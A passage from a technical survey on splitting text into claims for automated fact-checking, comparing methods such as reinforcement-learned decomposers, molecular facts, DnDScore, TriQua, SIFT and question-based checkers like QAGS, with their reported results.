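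$$\text{Conf}(c)=\left|P(\text{True}\mid c)-P(\text{False}\mid c)\right|$$

When the verifiers also received retrieved passages, Llama 3 8B was most confident at atomicity 0, an older Llama 7B at 1, and T5-3B, which had been fine-tuned for fact-checking, at 2. The T5 result means little because its confidence varied by only about 0.002 across claim sizes. The two Llama models' confidence varied by tenths, so they seem to handle some sizes better than others.

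### A policy that learns when to stop splitting

Lu and colleagues describe the ideal decomposer as the solution to a two-level optimization problem. Let $C_i$ be a text with the correct label $Y_i$, let $D(C_i\mid\pi)$ be the claims that a decomposer produces from it under the splitting policy $\pi$, and let $V(c)$ be the verifier's verdict on claim $c$. In slightly simplified notation, the problem is

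$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_i\left[\mathbb{1}\Big(Y_i=\bigwedge_{c\in D(C_i\mid\pi)}V(c)\Big)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}f\big(D(C_i\mid\pi'),\pi'\big)$$

The symbol $\bigwedge$ means that the text passes only if every claim passes. The upper level asks for as many correct verdicts as possible, and the lower level chooses the policy that does best on a score $f$. Solving such problems exactly is impractical, so Lu and colleagues approximate a solution with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behavior according to a numerical reward. Their method works as follows:

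1. The policy looks at the current list of claims, which at first contains only the whole text. It chooses "split" or "stop" for one claim at a time, taking larger claims first.
2. If it chooses "split", Llama 3 70B divides the claim into two parts of about equal length and content.
3. The verifier judges the two parts. The reward is their average confidence minus the confidence for the original claim.
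4. The process ends when the policy has chosen "stop" for every claim.

For example, if the verifier's confidence is 0.40 for a claim and 0.70 and 0.50 for its two parts, the reward is $0.60-0.40=0.20$. Training changes only the policy, a small network with 4.73 million parameters, and leaves both language models unchanged.

The upper level of the problem is about accuracy, but the reward uses only the verifier's confidence, because nobody has labeled the newly created claims. Lu and colleagues justify this with a correlation of 0.88 between confidence and accuracy. That correlation is across groups of results for different datasets, verifiers and claim sizes, so it doesn't show that splitting a particular claim until the verifier is more confident makes the verdict more likely to be right.

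The policy's main reported gains over four fixed prompts average 0.07 in confidence and 0.12 in accuracy. The accuracy figure comes only from the PerplexityAI biographies. The table below compares the policy with the mean of the four prompts, with Llama 3 8B as the verifier and the published results averaged over claims of two and four pieces.

| Source of the biographies | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
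|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| ChatGPT | +0.08 | −0.11 |

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can raise confidence without improving accuracy. They describe the accuracy gains on ChatGPT's biographies as negligible, but average accuracy on those biographies fell. For ChatGPT claims of four pieces, checked with retrieved passages, the policy was 65.2% accurate, compared with 80.9% to 88.7% for the prompts.

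They attribute this to ChatGPT's claims being more complex and too hard for a weak verifier. The share of true claims in each set may matter more. Six of the twelve prompt results for four-piece ChatGPT claims are exactly 83.5%, and five of the twelve for PerplexityAI are exactly 39.2%. These are probably the scores for rejecting every claim, which would mean that about one in six of the ChatGPT claims and three in five of the PerplexityAI claims were true. A policy that made the verifier accept more claims would then lower accuracy on the ChatGPT set and raise it on the PerplexityAI set, even if the verifier got no better at telling true claims from false ones.

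### Rewarding correct verdicts

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* trains the decomposer with a reward that depends partly on whether the verdict is right. The decomposer is Llama 3.1 8B, which receives the user's question, the sentence to split and two sentences on either side.

It first learns from a teacher, the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The teacher finds the verifiable part of a sentence, makes it standalone, lists the relationships in it and then extracts the claims. The smaller model trains on about 13,700 of these worked examples. Reinforcement learning follows, on 2,300 labeled claims from the dataset that Lu and colleagues built. For each input, the model writes eight different splits, and training favors those that score above the group's average. The score is the sum of three rewards, each between 0 and 1:

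- Format: the output contains the reasoning and a readable list of claims in the right places.
- Claim quality: another language model applies a checklist to each claim. A claim that isn't a complete, verifiable sentence gets zero. For the rest, 40% of the score depends on whether the claim would find relevant evidence by itself, 30% on explicit names, 15% on necessary qualifiers and 15% on adding nothing new.
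- Agreement with the verifier: the reward is $1-(\bar p-\ell)^2$, where $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities for the claims, and $\ell$ is 1 if the sentence is supported and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the verifier gives a sentence's only claim a 95% chance of being true. The verifier's confidence is $0.95-0.05=0.90$ whether or not the claim is true. The agreement reward is almost 1 if the sentence is supported but about 0.10 if it isn't, so training discourages splits that lead the verifier to make confident mistakes.

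The trained 8B decomposer averaged 71.4% balanced accuracy over six test settings, the highest of any method compared. The same base model averaged 69.6% with VeriScore's prompt and 64.3% with FActScore's prompt, and the policy from Lu and colleagues averaged 64.7%. The trained model also scored slightly higher than its teacher on macro-F1 (71.8 versus 71.1), which is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts.

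The average combines very different results for different types of text. Balanced accuracy was about 79% on the four biography settings, which came from the same dataset as the training claims, but only 56% on the long answers in FELM and BingChat, not far above guessing.

The researchers also removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. In this table, the PerplexityAI inputs are single sentences from biographies and the FELM inputs are whole answers.

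| Training | PerplexityAI: macro-F1 | Claims per input | FELM: macro-F1 | Claims per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 67.5 | 2.00 | 68.6 | 5.05 |
| Format and verifier rewards | 72.7 | 1.49 | 64.9 | 3.40 |
| Teacher's examples | 71.6 | 2.28 | 66.4 | 5.01 |
| Teacher's examples and all three rewards | 73.2 | 2.36 | 67.2 | 5.22 |

Without a teacher or a quality checklist, the verifier reward led to fewer and larger claims, which helped on biographies but hurt on FELM. The full training recovered some of the loss, but the FELM result was still 1.3 points below the untrained model's. A decomposer can therefore learn a claim size that improves results with its verifier on one kind of text and worsens them on another.

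Some of the benefit carried over to ClearCheck-8B, a verifier that was not used in training. With it, the trained decomposer had higher balanced accuracy than the untrained one in four of the six settings.

### What confidence misses

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* compares its new decomposer with an older policy from Lu and colleagues. On BingChat's long Copilot responses, the older policy produced an average of 1.7 claims per response, while the new decomposer produced about 31.

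| Method | Supported responses accepted | Unsupported responses rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from Lu and colleagues | 93.7% | 8.0% | 50.9% |
| Trained 8B decomposer | 61.1% | 50.0% | 55.5% |

The policy accepted 92% of the unsupported responses, which makes it almost useless for finding errors in a draft. The new decomposer caught half of the unsupported responses, but it also rejected nearly 40% of the good ones.

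A confidence reward could easily produce this behavior. If a verifier already assigns high confidence to a long response, splitting the response is unlikely to raise that confidence and may lower it. The policy then gets a higher reward by stopping, even when checking a smaller claim would have exposed the error.

The comparison doesn't prove that the reward was responsible, because the two methods also used different verifiers and inputs. The older policy used Llama 3 8B as its verifier and received whole responses, while the new decomposer used MiniCheck-7B and received one sentence at a time. Verifiers can also be lenient with long texts even without a learned policy, as GPT-4o-mini was with whole Copilot responses in tests by Hu and colleagues. But confidence is a poor reward by itself, since it can be equally high for right and wrong verdicts.

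### Rewarding each question for its effect

A reward based on the final verdict doesn't show which claim or question helped to reach it. *DecomposeRL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) addresses this while training a model to write questions about a claim and answer them from a document. A second model predicts the verdict from all the answers, then again with one answer left out.

| Verdict with all answers | Verdict without this answer | Score for the question |
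|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 |
| Right | Right | ½ |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 |

The reward for the whole set is its lowest score, so several good questions can't make up for a misleading one. An earlier version asked the second model to rate each question's relevance, but nearly every question scored about 0.9, including some that led to the wrong verdict.

This is one of seven rewards. The others cover the format, the final verdict, the number of questions, their variety, whether the answers are sufficient, and the quality of each question and answer. After training on 5,464 claims, the 7-billion-parameter model had a balanced accuracy of 86.3% on familiar kinds of claims and 69.8% on unfamiliar ones. Roy Dipta and colleagues report that it matched models about four times its size.

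The leave-one-out score works better for judging claims than for correcting them. If a claim contains two independent errors, leaving out the question that exposes one of them doesn't change the verdict, because the other error is enough to refute the claim. Each question then scores only ½, although an editor would need both to correct the claim.

### Giving each claim its own evidence

A well-sized claim is still hard to check if the evidence for it is scattered across several articles. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* keeps the claims fixed and varies the evidence. Its dataset has 399 complex claims that spread on Twitter during five breaking news events. The researchers split them into 1,169 subclaims with a FActScore-style prompt and checked the results by hand. Annotators then read news articles from around the time of each event, labeled each subclaim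 true, false or unverified, and highlighted the sentences that justified the label.

One of the claims is that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Its four subclaims cover the crash, the number of people, the location and the route. The evidence for the number is one sentence, which lists 144 passengers and six crew, a total of 150, so that subclaim is false. The full evidence for the claim is five paragraphs long, mostly about other details.

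Qwen3-14B judged whether each whole claim was true or false. In one setup, the prompt repeated all the evidence after every subclaim, and in the other, it gave each subclaim only its own highlighted sentences. The researchers ran both setups with and without the annotators' verdicts on the subclaims. Without any splitting, macro-F1 was 0.564.

| Verdicts in the prompt | All the evidence repeated | Each subclaim's own evidence |
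|---|---|---|
| Annotators' verdicts | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| None | 0.581 | 0.549 |

Splitting with matched evidence and correct verdicts raised F1 by 0.063. With repeated evidence and correct verdicts, the gain was 0.023, which was not statistically significant in a bootstrap test. On two other datasets, where the prompt contained no verdicts, F1 fell with repeated evidence. It dropped from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact and from 0.737 to 0.725 on COVID-Fact, though the second drop was also not significant.

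Without the annotators' verdicts, matched evidence gave a lower F1 than leaving the claim whole (lower right cell of the table). The 0.627 is an upper limit for this setup, since no working pipeline starts with correct verdicts on its subclaims.

Correct verdicts on the subclaims don't always determine the verdict on the whole claim. The dataset labels the Germanwings claim "true" even though its number is wrong. The researchers defend the label by arguing that the tweet was an early report and the crash mattered more than the exact count. A rule that every subclaim must pass would reject the claim. For a program that corrects drafts, the overall label hardly matters, because the number needs fixing either way.

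### Wrong verdicts and abstentions

The researchers next replaced the annotators' verdicts with predictions from Qwen3-14B and a graph neural network, which represents the tweets and articles as linked points. Both models used the full evidence.

| Result | Qwen3-14B | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 on subclaims | 56.9% | 45.8% |
| Subclaims labeled "unverified" | 15.8% | 35.0% |
| False subclaims that it labeled false | 31.4% | 3.9% |
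| Whole-claim F1, own evidence | 0.596 | 0.584 |
| Whole-claim F1, repeated evidence | 0.434 | 0.442 |

The network was much worse at judging subclaims, but its verdicts led to nearly the same results on whole claims. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* attributes this to the network's frequent abstentions. The final judge can still rely on the evidence when a subclaim is labeled "unverified", but a wrong "true" or "false" label pushes it toward the wrong answer.

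This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary abstention by itself, and the network's result with matched evidence had a standard deviation of 0.12 across runs. The network also identified only about one in 25 false subclaims, so a program that left "unverified" claims unchanged would keep most of the errors. Abstention is safer than a wrong verdict only if the program responds to it, for example by searching again or warning the reader.

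### How splitting makes cheap verifiers useful

Splitting can also divide the work between an expensive model that interprets the text and a cheap one that reads the evidence. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues) tested this in October 2026 on comments from peer reviews of scientific papers. A reviewer might complain that a paper tests its method on only one model, when its appendix reports results for a second. The benchmark has 9,267 comments on 217 papers, with labels based on expert judgments.

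GPT-5.5 can check a comment by reading the whole paper, but doing this for every comment is expensive. Jev is a "decision model", which writes no text and only returns the probability that a statement holds for a document. It costs \$0.042 per million input tokens, compared with \$5 for GPT-5.5. In PremiseCheck, GPT-5.5 is given only the comment and rewrites it as one to six explicit premises. Jev then checks each premise against the paper, and the lowest probability becomes the comment's score.

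The table shows the results for 6,466 comments on papers about language processing. An AUROC of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUROC | Cost per comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judges the whole comment | 63.2 | \$0.0217 |
| Jev judges the whole comment | 49.9 | \$0.0005 |
| GPT-5.5 splits, Jev checks | 63.0 | \$0.0111 |
| GPT-5.5 splits without reasoning, Jev checks | 63.1 | \$0.0053 |
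| GPT-5.5 splits and checks | 62.7 | \$0.0678 |

Splitting raised Jev's accuracy from chance to GPT-5.5's level, at a half or a quarter of GPT-5.5's cost. It did not improve GPT-5.5's accuracy and tripled its cost, because the model had to read the paper again for each premise. Jev evidently had difficulty with the comments, which mix several assertions and leave some unstated. On 452 premises that people had written out about papers, Jev's AUROC was 83.8 and GPT-5.5's was 81.2.

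The result mostly held in other fields. When GPT-5.5 used reasoning to write the premises, PremiseCheck scored 68.7 on machine learning reviews and 67.5 on natural science reviews, compared with 66.9 and 67.8 for GPT-5.5 alone. Without reasoning, PremiseCheck was 3.2 and 1.7 points behind GPT-5.5, though neither difference was statistically significant.

Splitting comments into premises doesn't help every verifier that takes little compute. MiniCheck-7B scored 59.5 on whole comments about language-processing papers but only 54.0 on the premises. It gave a probability below 0.3 to 25.5% of the premises that didn't claim an omission, compared with 11.2% for Jev. If the verifiers rejected premises independently at these rates, with an average of 3.3 premises per comment, MiniCheck would flag about 62% of comments and Jev about 32%.

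Premises also need the right kind of evidence. Some are about the paper, and others are general knowledge, such as the claim that a method is a standard baseline. PremiseCheck first has Jev sort the premises into these two kinds, then asks whether the general-knowledge premises are true, rather than whether they are true according to the paper. In a test on machine learning reviews, checking every premise against the paper lowered AUROC from 61.8 to 58.8.

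The decomposer caused many of the remaining mistakes. Song and colleagues examined 50 correct comments on language-processing papers that PremiseCheck had wrongly flagged. In 29 of them, the error came from the decomposer's premises, which added to, redirected or blurred what the reviewer had said.

Much of the saving also disappears when a model can check many comments together. GPT-5.5 without reasoning, given all of a review's comments in one call, reached an AUROC of 67.8 for about \$0.0017 per comment. A batched version of PremiseCheck, which also asked about each premise in several ways, reached 69.0 for about \$0.0043, and the difference in accuracy wasn't significant. A program checking a finished draft has all its claims at once, so one pass by a strong model may be better value. PremiseCheck was more useful for choosing which comments a person should read. Among papers with at least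 one false comment, the three comments it ranked as most suspicious included an error 40% of the time, compared with 29% for GPT-5.5.

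## Experiments on how much context a claim must keep

A claim can be the right size for its verifier and still not make clear who or what it is about. If the claim about the footballer Ann Jansson's medal gives only her name, the verifier could confirm it using the page of an athlete with the same name. Adding her birthday and club rules out the athlete, but the verifier may then reject a true claim because the source leaves out one of those details.

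Decontextualization means rewriting a claim so that it makes sense without the surrounding text. Several experiments test how much context to add, or try to avoid adding any to the claim itself.

### Biographies that merge namesakes

Biographies that combine different people with the same name, like the one of "Dick Hanley" that mixes a swimmer with a football coach, aren't rare. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 people or other entries. Language models wrote a biography for each name from five retrieved passages, which could describe different people. One biography with a FActScore of 100% begins with John Hemming, a historian and explorer of the Amazon, then gives him a physics degree that belongs to another John Hemming.

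The proposed correction, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the whole group against that page. If $\mathcal{A}_{y,i}$ is the $i$th group of facts in response $y$ and $\mathcal{C}_i^*$ is its page, the score is

$$\text{D-FActScore}(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_i\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{y,i}}\mathbb{1}[\,\mathcal{C}_i^*\text{ supports }a\,]$$

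The Hemming biography drops to 71%. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama did better than Tulu on the first measure but worse on the second. Llama was good at copying sentences from the retrieved passages, while Tulu was better at distinguishing between the people.

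An automated version, in which GPT-3.5 groups the facts and ChatGPT checks them, ranks the models in the same order. But it finds only about half of the drop for Llama, from 95.3% to 86.4%. The method also needs sources already sorted by person, such as Wikipedia's separate pages for each John Hemming. A web search returns a mixture of pages about different people with that name.

### The two criteria for molecular facts

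Gunjal and Durrett instead put the identifying detail into the claim. They call the result a molecular fact, which has to meet two criteria. Let $c$ be a claim and $I(c)$ its meaning in the draft.

- Decontextuality: the rewritten claim $m$, read alone, must mean $I(c)$.
- Minimality: among the set $\mathcal{M}$ of rewrites that do this, choose the one that the most documents support.

If $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support $m$, the second criterion selects

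$$\arg\max_{m\in\mathcal{M}}|\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

For example, "Jason Martin, the rugby player" is better than "Jason Martin, the former North Queensland Cowboys player" because more documents about him would support the first description.

The formula is an ideal that a program cannot calculate, because nobody can count every supporting document. It also cannot rank rewrites of a false claim, since no document supports any of them and they all score zero. The advice to identify people by details that sources usually mention still applies to false claims.

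The procedure uses two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo. The first has the model identify the claim's main subject and use its stored knowledge to check whether several people or things share that name. If they do, the model picks a type of detail that would separate them, such as profession, birth year or location. For example, "Charles Osgood" needs such a detail, unlike "Julius Robert Oppenheimer". The second prompt has the model rewrite the claim using the draft and the chosen type of detail.

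This assumes only one name in the claim is ambiguous. It also relies on the model's memory, so it can miss an obscure namesake, who may be the person a search turns up.

### Testing for too much context

In their first experiment, Gunjal and Durrett looked for rewrites that had added an unnecessary fact. They used 812 claims from Factcheck-Bench's ChatGPT answers and two simpler rewriting prompts, a basic request to add context from the answer and the more restrictive prompt from SAFE.

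The rewrite of one claim, "The album was released in 2018", names the album, "Blackpink in Your Area", as it should, but also says that it is a compilation. A language model wrote an article to test whether such additions matter. The article supported every fact in the answer except the added one. If a verifier accepted the original claim based on this article but rejected the rewrite, the program flagged the rewrite.

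It flagged 13.4% of claims with the basic prompt and 3.9% with SAFE's. Gunjal and Durrett read the flagged claims and found that many of the additions were necessary. For example, "All taxes must be paid by April 15" needs "In the US". Rewrites that did add too much made up 9.6% of all claims with the basic prompt and 1.7% with SAFE's. The experiment didn't include the molecular procedure, so it doesn't show how often that procedure adds too much.

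### Testing for too little

The second experiment used 726 claims from the ambiguous biographies. The verifier, AlignScore, checked each claim against the pages of everyone who shared the subject's name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page.

| Form of the claim | All claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
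| Atomic, no added context | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Basic prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

Any added context helped. The basic prompt had the best overall accuracy because about 84% of the claims were supported, and it did best on those. The molecular procedure did best on unsupported claims, but there were only about 116 of them, so it beat the basic prompt by about six claims. It still got more than 60% of them wrong, so adding a profession or birth year isn't enough to make this verifier good at finding errors.

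The added detail also causes some new mistakes. With atomic claims, 16.2% of all claims were true but matched more than one person's page. The molecular procedure cut this to 9.2%, but true claims that the verifier couldn't match to any page rose from 1.8% to 4.8%.

A small review of 25 claims favours the molecular procedure more strongly. The procedure produced 13 rewrites that were clear without adding too much, compared with six for SAFE's prompt and four for the basic prompt. SAFE's prompt never added too much but left 19 of the 25 claims ambiguous. The basic prompt added too much to 14.

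Context includes more than names. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) point out in *MedScore* that medical answers depend on conditions. "Take this medicine twice a day if you weigh over 50 kilograms" becomes different advice without the weight condition, even when it is clear which medicine is meant. Their decomposer keeps such conditions in the claims and extracts up to three times as many valid facts as existing methods.

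### Showing the verifier two versions

Adding context to a claim leaves the verifier unsure which part to judge. If "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, won a medal" fails verification, the claim about the medal may be wrong, or the source may not mention football. For this reason, *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) keeps the small claim separate from its context.

The published version, *DNDSCORE* (2025), illustrates what happens otherwise with a made-up biography that calls the film director Quentin Tarantino "one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema". The decade is the sentence's only error, but the sentence's score depends on when the pipeline adds context.

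| Method | Resulting claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | He was a director. He worked in 1930s cinema. He was highly influential in directing. | 2/3 |
| Split, then add context | All three claims now mention the 1930s. | 0/3 |
| Add context, then split | The three original points, now with his name, plus "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker." | 3/4 |

The second method counts one error three times. The third gives credit for a fact that the biography's first sentence already stated, and would do so again for every sentence that gets the same introduction.

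DnDScore gives the verifier the source document, the small claim and the rewritten claim. The verifier judges the small claim and uses the rewritten one as context. In the Tarantino example, it can judge "He was a director" knowing who "he" is, without also having to accept the rewritten claim's reference to the 1930s. A companion prompt, DnD, produces both versions of every claim in one call. Claimify gives a verifier similar information within a single sentence by putting square brackets around what the decomposer added.

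The rewriting is uneven. One method, working from a sentence about the actor Liam Neeson, turned "Schindler's List is a film" into a claim that also names the director, Steven Spielberg. DnD produced a claim that "the mid-1990s" means the years around 1995, which doesn't need checking.

The Russellian splits had a FActScore of 33.0%. On the same biographies, adding context to the claims raised the score to 46.0%, and DnDScore raised it as high as 61.5%. When the verifier had both versions of a claim, 17.0% of verdicts changed, nearly all of them (16.5 points) from false to true.

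Some of these changes must be improvements, since a verifier can easily reject "He was a director" when nothing identifies "he". But a verifier may also be more likely to accept a claim when it is worded fluently and in detail. Either effect could raise the score. If a program is meant to find errors, a change that almost always turns rejections into acceptances needs to be tested against human labels before anyone relies on it.

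### Qualifiers and partial credit

TriQua keeps the context attached to the claim but scores it separately. In Liu and colleagues' example about France's population, the date and scope are qualifiers on the triple that gives the figure. The search query includes the triple and both qualifiers, so the search targets the right population figure. The verifier then quotes any words that are wrong, and a program matches them to the triple or a qualifier.

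The example text also says that France is in Europe, so it has two triples and two qualifiers, or four units in total. If only the year were wrong, TriQua would score the text 3/4. VeriScore, which makes one claim from each of the two sentences, would give it 1/2.

A repeated unit counts only once. For example, a sentence about the footballer Ronaldo winning two trophies with Corinthians becomes two triples, each with the qualifier "played for Corinthians", so the club would otherwise be counted twice.

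Liu and colleagues ran each method with five language models in turn and compared the scores with human FActScore labels for 157 ChatGPT biographies. RefChecker is a similar system that uses triples without qualifiers. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Method | Correlation with human scores | Average error, in percentage points |
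|---|---|---|
| TriQua | 0.89–0.91 | 7.9–8.5 |
| RefChecker | 0.86–0.90 | 8.5–10.1 |
| VeriScore | 0.88–0.89 | 8.7–9.0 |

TriQua had the lowest average error with all five models, but it beat the runner-up by only 0.3 to 0.9 points. With three of the five models, RefChecker was better at putting the biographies in the right order.

Even that small lead seems to come from how the claims were counted. When Liu and colleagues scored each triple and its qualifiers as one claim, TriQua's average error rose above VeriScore's with every model. The human scores are shares of small atomic facts, so a method that gives credit for small parts can match them more easily. This is a reason to use partial credit when estimating a FActScore, but it isn't evidence that qualifiers help a verifier reach better verdicts.

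A separate test of verdicts used 1,590 short claims that came with their evidence. TriQua did slightly better overall than the other two splitting methods, but judging the claims without splitting them scored 0.3 to 4.1 F1 points higher than TriQua with all five models. TriQua scored lower mainly because it rejected claims labeled as supported.

Some of those rejections were justified. Liu and colleagues read 50 cases in which TriQua had rejected a claim that both the label and the whole-claim check accepted. In 23, the claim contained a flaw, such as an exaggeration or an unsupported modifier. In 20, TriQua had been too strict about a reasonable paraphrase or inference. An editor would want to know about those 23 flaws, although the benchmark counts the rejections as errors.

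### Fixed slots lose more than atomic claims

A decomposer can also sort a claim's details into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) tested this approach with three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on each of four fact-checking datasets.

The model looks for a passage that supports or contradicts each slot that applies to the claim, then combines the results. Checking by slots did worse than direct checking in ten of the twelve combinations. The largest loss was 27.6 points, when Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the short claims in FEVER fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. Ordinary atomic splitting never lowered accuracy by more than 7.4 points, and with the same model and dataset it raised accuracy to 93.3%.

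Splitting by slots breaks up even a simple claim that atomic splitting might leave nearly whole. A "when" or "where" checked alone is separated from its event, which is the same problem as with the three separate claims about Jansson's medal.

After the slots have produced a verdict, Dey and Collomosse's system, SIFT, has the model search the evidence again for a passage that settles the full claim. The model can reverse a rejection if it finds a supporting passage, or an acceptance if it finds a contradicting one. It has to copy the passage word for word, and if it finds none, the first verdict stands.

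Across the ten combinations where slots had done worse, this recovered an average of 53.2% of the lost accuracy. Recovery varied widely by model, from 21% for Llama 3.1 8B to 66% for Gemma and 77% for Qwen3 4B (calculated from the published figures). Plain atomic splitting was still more accurate than the repaired slots in eight of the twelve combinations. Dey and Collomosse keep the slots anyway because their later checks require a link between each part and the passage that supports it.

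Accuracy also doesn't show whether a system had good evidence for accepting a claim, so Dey and Collomosse measure the share of "supported" verdicts whose cited passage entails the claim, according to an entailment model. When Llama checked claims directly on the DP dataset, its accuracy was 67.4%, but only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts met this test. With slots, accuracy fell to 51.4%, while the share that met the test rose to 72.5%.

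Rechecking against the full claim is less useful when the claim was already split sensibly. Adding this step to atomic splitting raised accuracy in nine of the twelve combinations but lowered the share of accepted claims that were well supported in eleven. The models accepted more claims overall, including more with weak evidence.

### Patchwork support

Evidence can support every part of a claim without supporting the claim as a whole. In an invented example, the claim is "Lind won gold in Oslo in 2019." One article reports that Lind won gold in Bergen, another that Lind finished fourth in Oslo, and a third that Lind raced somewhere in 2019. Each part of the claim has a supporting passage, but the claim is false. Dey and Collomosse call this patchwork aggregation.

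Several documents can together support a claim, as long as they describe the same event. For example, one report might give the winner of the 2019 Oslo race and another might give the date of that race.

SIFT's last stage compares the full claim with every three-sentence stretch of the evidence to check whether its support is pieced together from separate passages. It can reject a claim that earlier stages accepted on such support if no stretch comes close to entailing the claim, or if one strongly contradicts it. A high entailment score for the evidence as a whole protects the claim from rejection. The last stage can also accept some claims that earlier stages rejected.

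It raised the share of well-supported acceptances in ten of the twelve combinations. With Qwen3 4B on 5PILS, a dataset with several documents per claim, the share rose from 55.5% to 77.5%. The last stage and the measure use the same entailment model, which could inflate the result, but the share also rose when measured with MiniCheck, from 46.0% to 61.5%.

The accuracy results are less convincing. For Qwen3 4B on 5PILS, the stage corrected 71 wrong verdicts but made 71 correct ones wrong. The stage produced three statistically significant accuracy gains, all on FEVER and SciFact, where each claim comes with a single piece of evidence and patchwork can't arise. Those gains came from accepting claims that SIFT had wrongly rejected. On the two datasets where patchwork was common, no change in accuracy was significant.

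The last stage doesn't solve the namesake problem either. If the earlier steps have collected passages about the wrong Ann Jansson, those passages may agree with each other perfectly. Dey and Collomosse found that most identity errors remained, because a later check can't add a passage that the system never selected.

### Choosing between the remedies

The four remedies give the verifier different things to judge. Here is how each would treat the sentence about the footballer's medal.

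| Remedy | What the verifier judges | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the claim | "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, won a medal" | The source doesn't mention football, so a true claim fails. |
| Show the context | "She won a medal", with the rewritten claim beside it | The verifier takes the context as true, or ignores it. |
| Attach qualifiers | (Ann Jansson, won, a medal), with the event and year as qualifiers | The name is still ambiguous unless a qualifier identifies her. |
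| Recheck the whole | The full sentence, after its parts | A rejection doesn't show which part is wrong. |

None of these experiments compares all four methods on the same claims, and the methods address different errors. Rewriting the claim or showing its context helps the verifier find the right person when a draft gives the footballer the athlete's medal. A draft that moves Lind's gold medal from Bergen to Oslo needs qualifiers or whole-claim checks, which keep the details of one event together.

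A program that corrects drafts should probably check small claims along with their context, then check each original sentence once with its subject identified. Checking the small claims shows where an error is, and checking the full sentence can expose a wrong connection between them. The second check will also reject some true sentences. If every small claim passes and only the sentence fails, the program should search again for evidence about the event it describes before changing the draft.

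## Experiments on the choice and wording of verification questions

Most of the experiments so far gave the verifier a statement to judge. Chain-of-Verification instead has the verifier answer a question, then compares the answer with the draft. If the planner writes a poor question, a claim can therefore go unchecked even when it is the right size and has enough context.

### When an answer counts as evidence

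A good verification question would have a different answer if the claim were false. "When did Texas secede from Mexico?" is a poor check on the claim that Texas was annexed in 1845, because the answer is 1836 either way. In *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) similarly say that knowing the answer to a question about a political claim should change the reader's belief about that claim.

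The size of that change can be calculated. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true before the check, $t$ the share of true claims that the check confirms, and $f$ the share of false claims that it confirms. If the check confirms the claim, the probability that it is true becomes

$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose that 70% of a model's claims are true. A yes/no question gets a yes for 95% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones. An open question gets an answer that matches the draft for 80% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. These rates are invented, but they show why a check that usually returns yes is of little use, since it also accepts most of the false claims.

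| Result | Yes/no check | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| True claims confirmed | 665 of 700 | 560 of 700 |
| False claims confirmed | 240 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
| Chance that a confirmed claim is true | 73% | 95% |
| Chance that a rejected claim is false | 63% | 66% |

A "yes" raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.70 to only about 0.73, because false claims get a "yes" almost as often as true ones. A matching answer to the open question raises it to about 0.95.

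The last row shows that when the answer to the open question doesn't match the draft, the claim is still true about a third of the time, perhaps because the model failed to recall the fact or worded it differently. Deleting every mismatched claim would remove 270 of the 300 errors but also 140 true claims, so it is better to check a mismatched claim again before deleting it.

### Hiding part of a sentence

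Researchers were already checking summaries with questions before chatbots were common. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built a checker called QAGS, which compares a summary with the news article it came from:

1. A program picks ten names and noun phrases from the summary to serve as answers.
2. A language model receives the summary and one of these answers, and writes questions that the answer would fit. QAGS removes duplicates, very short questions and ones that seem unanswerable, and keeps 20.
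3. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article.
4. The program measures how many words each pair of answers shares, and averages the results.

In one example, a summary states that the rugby player Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season against Castleford. The question written for the chosen answer, "Kevin Sinfield", is "Who scored their first try of the season?" The answer in the article is Joel Moon, so the summary is wrong. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) describes a similar checker that masks each name or noun phrase in the summary and uses the hidden words as the expected answer.

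If $S$ is the summary, $D$ the article, $a_i$ a chosen phrase and $q_i$ its question, checkers of this kind calculate

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{sim}\big(A(q_i,D),\,a_i\big)$$

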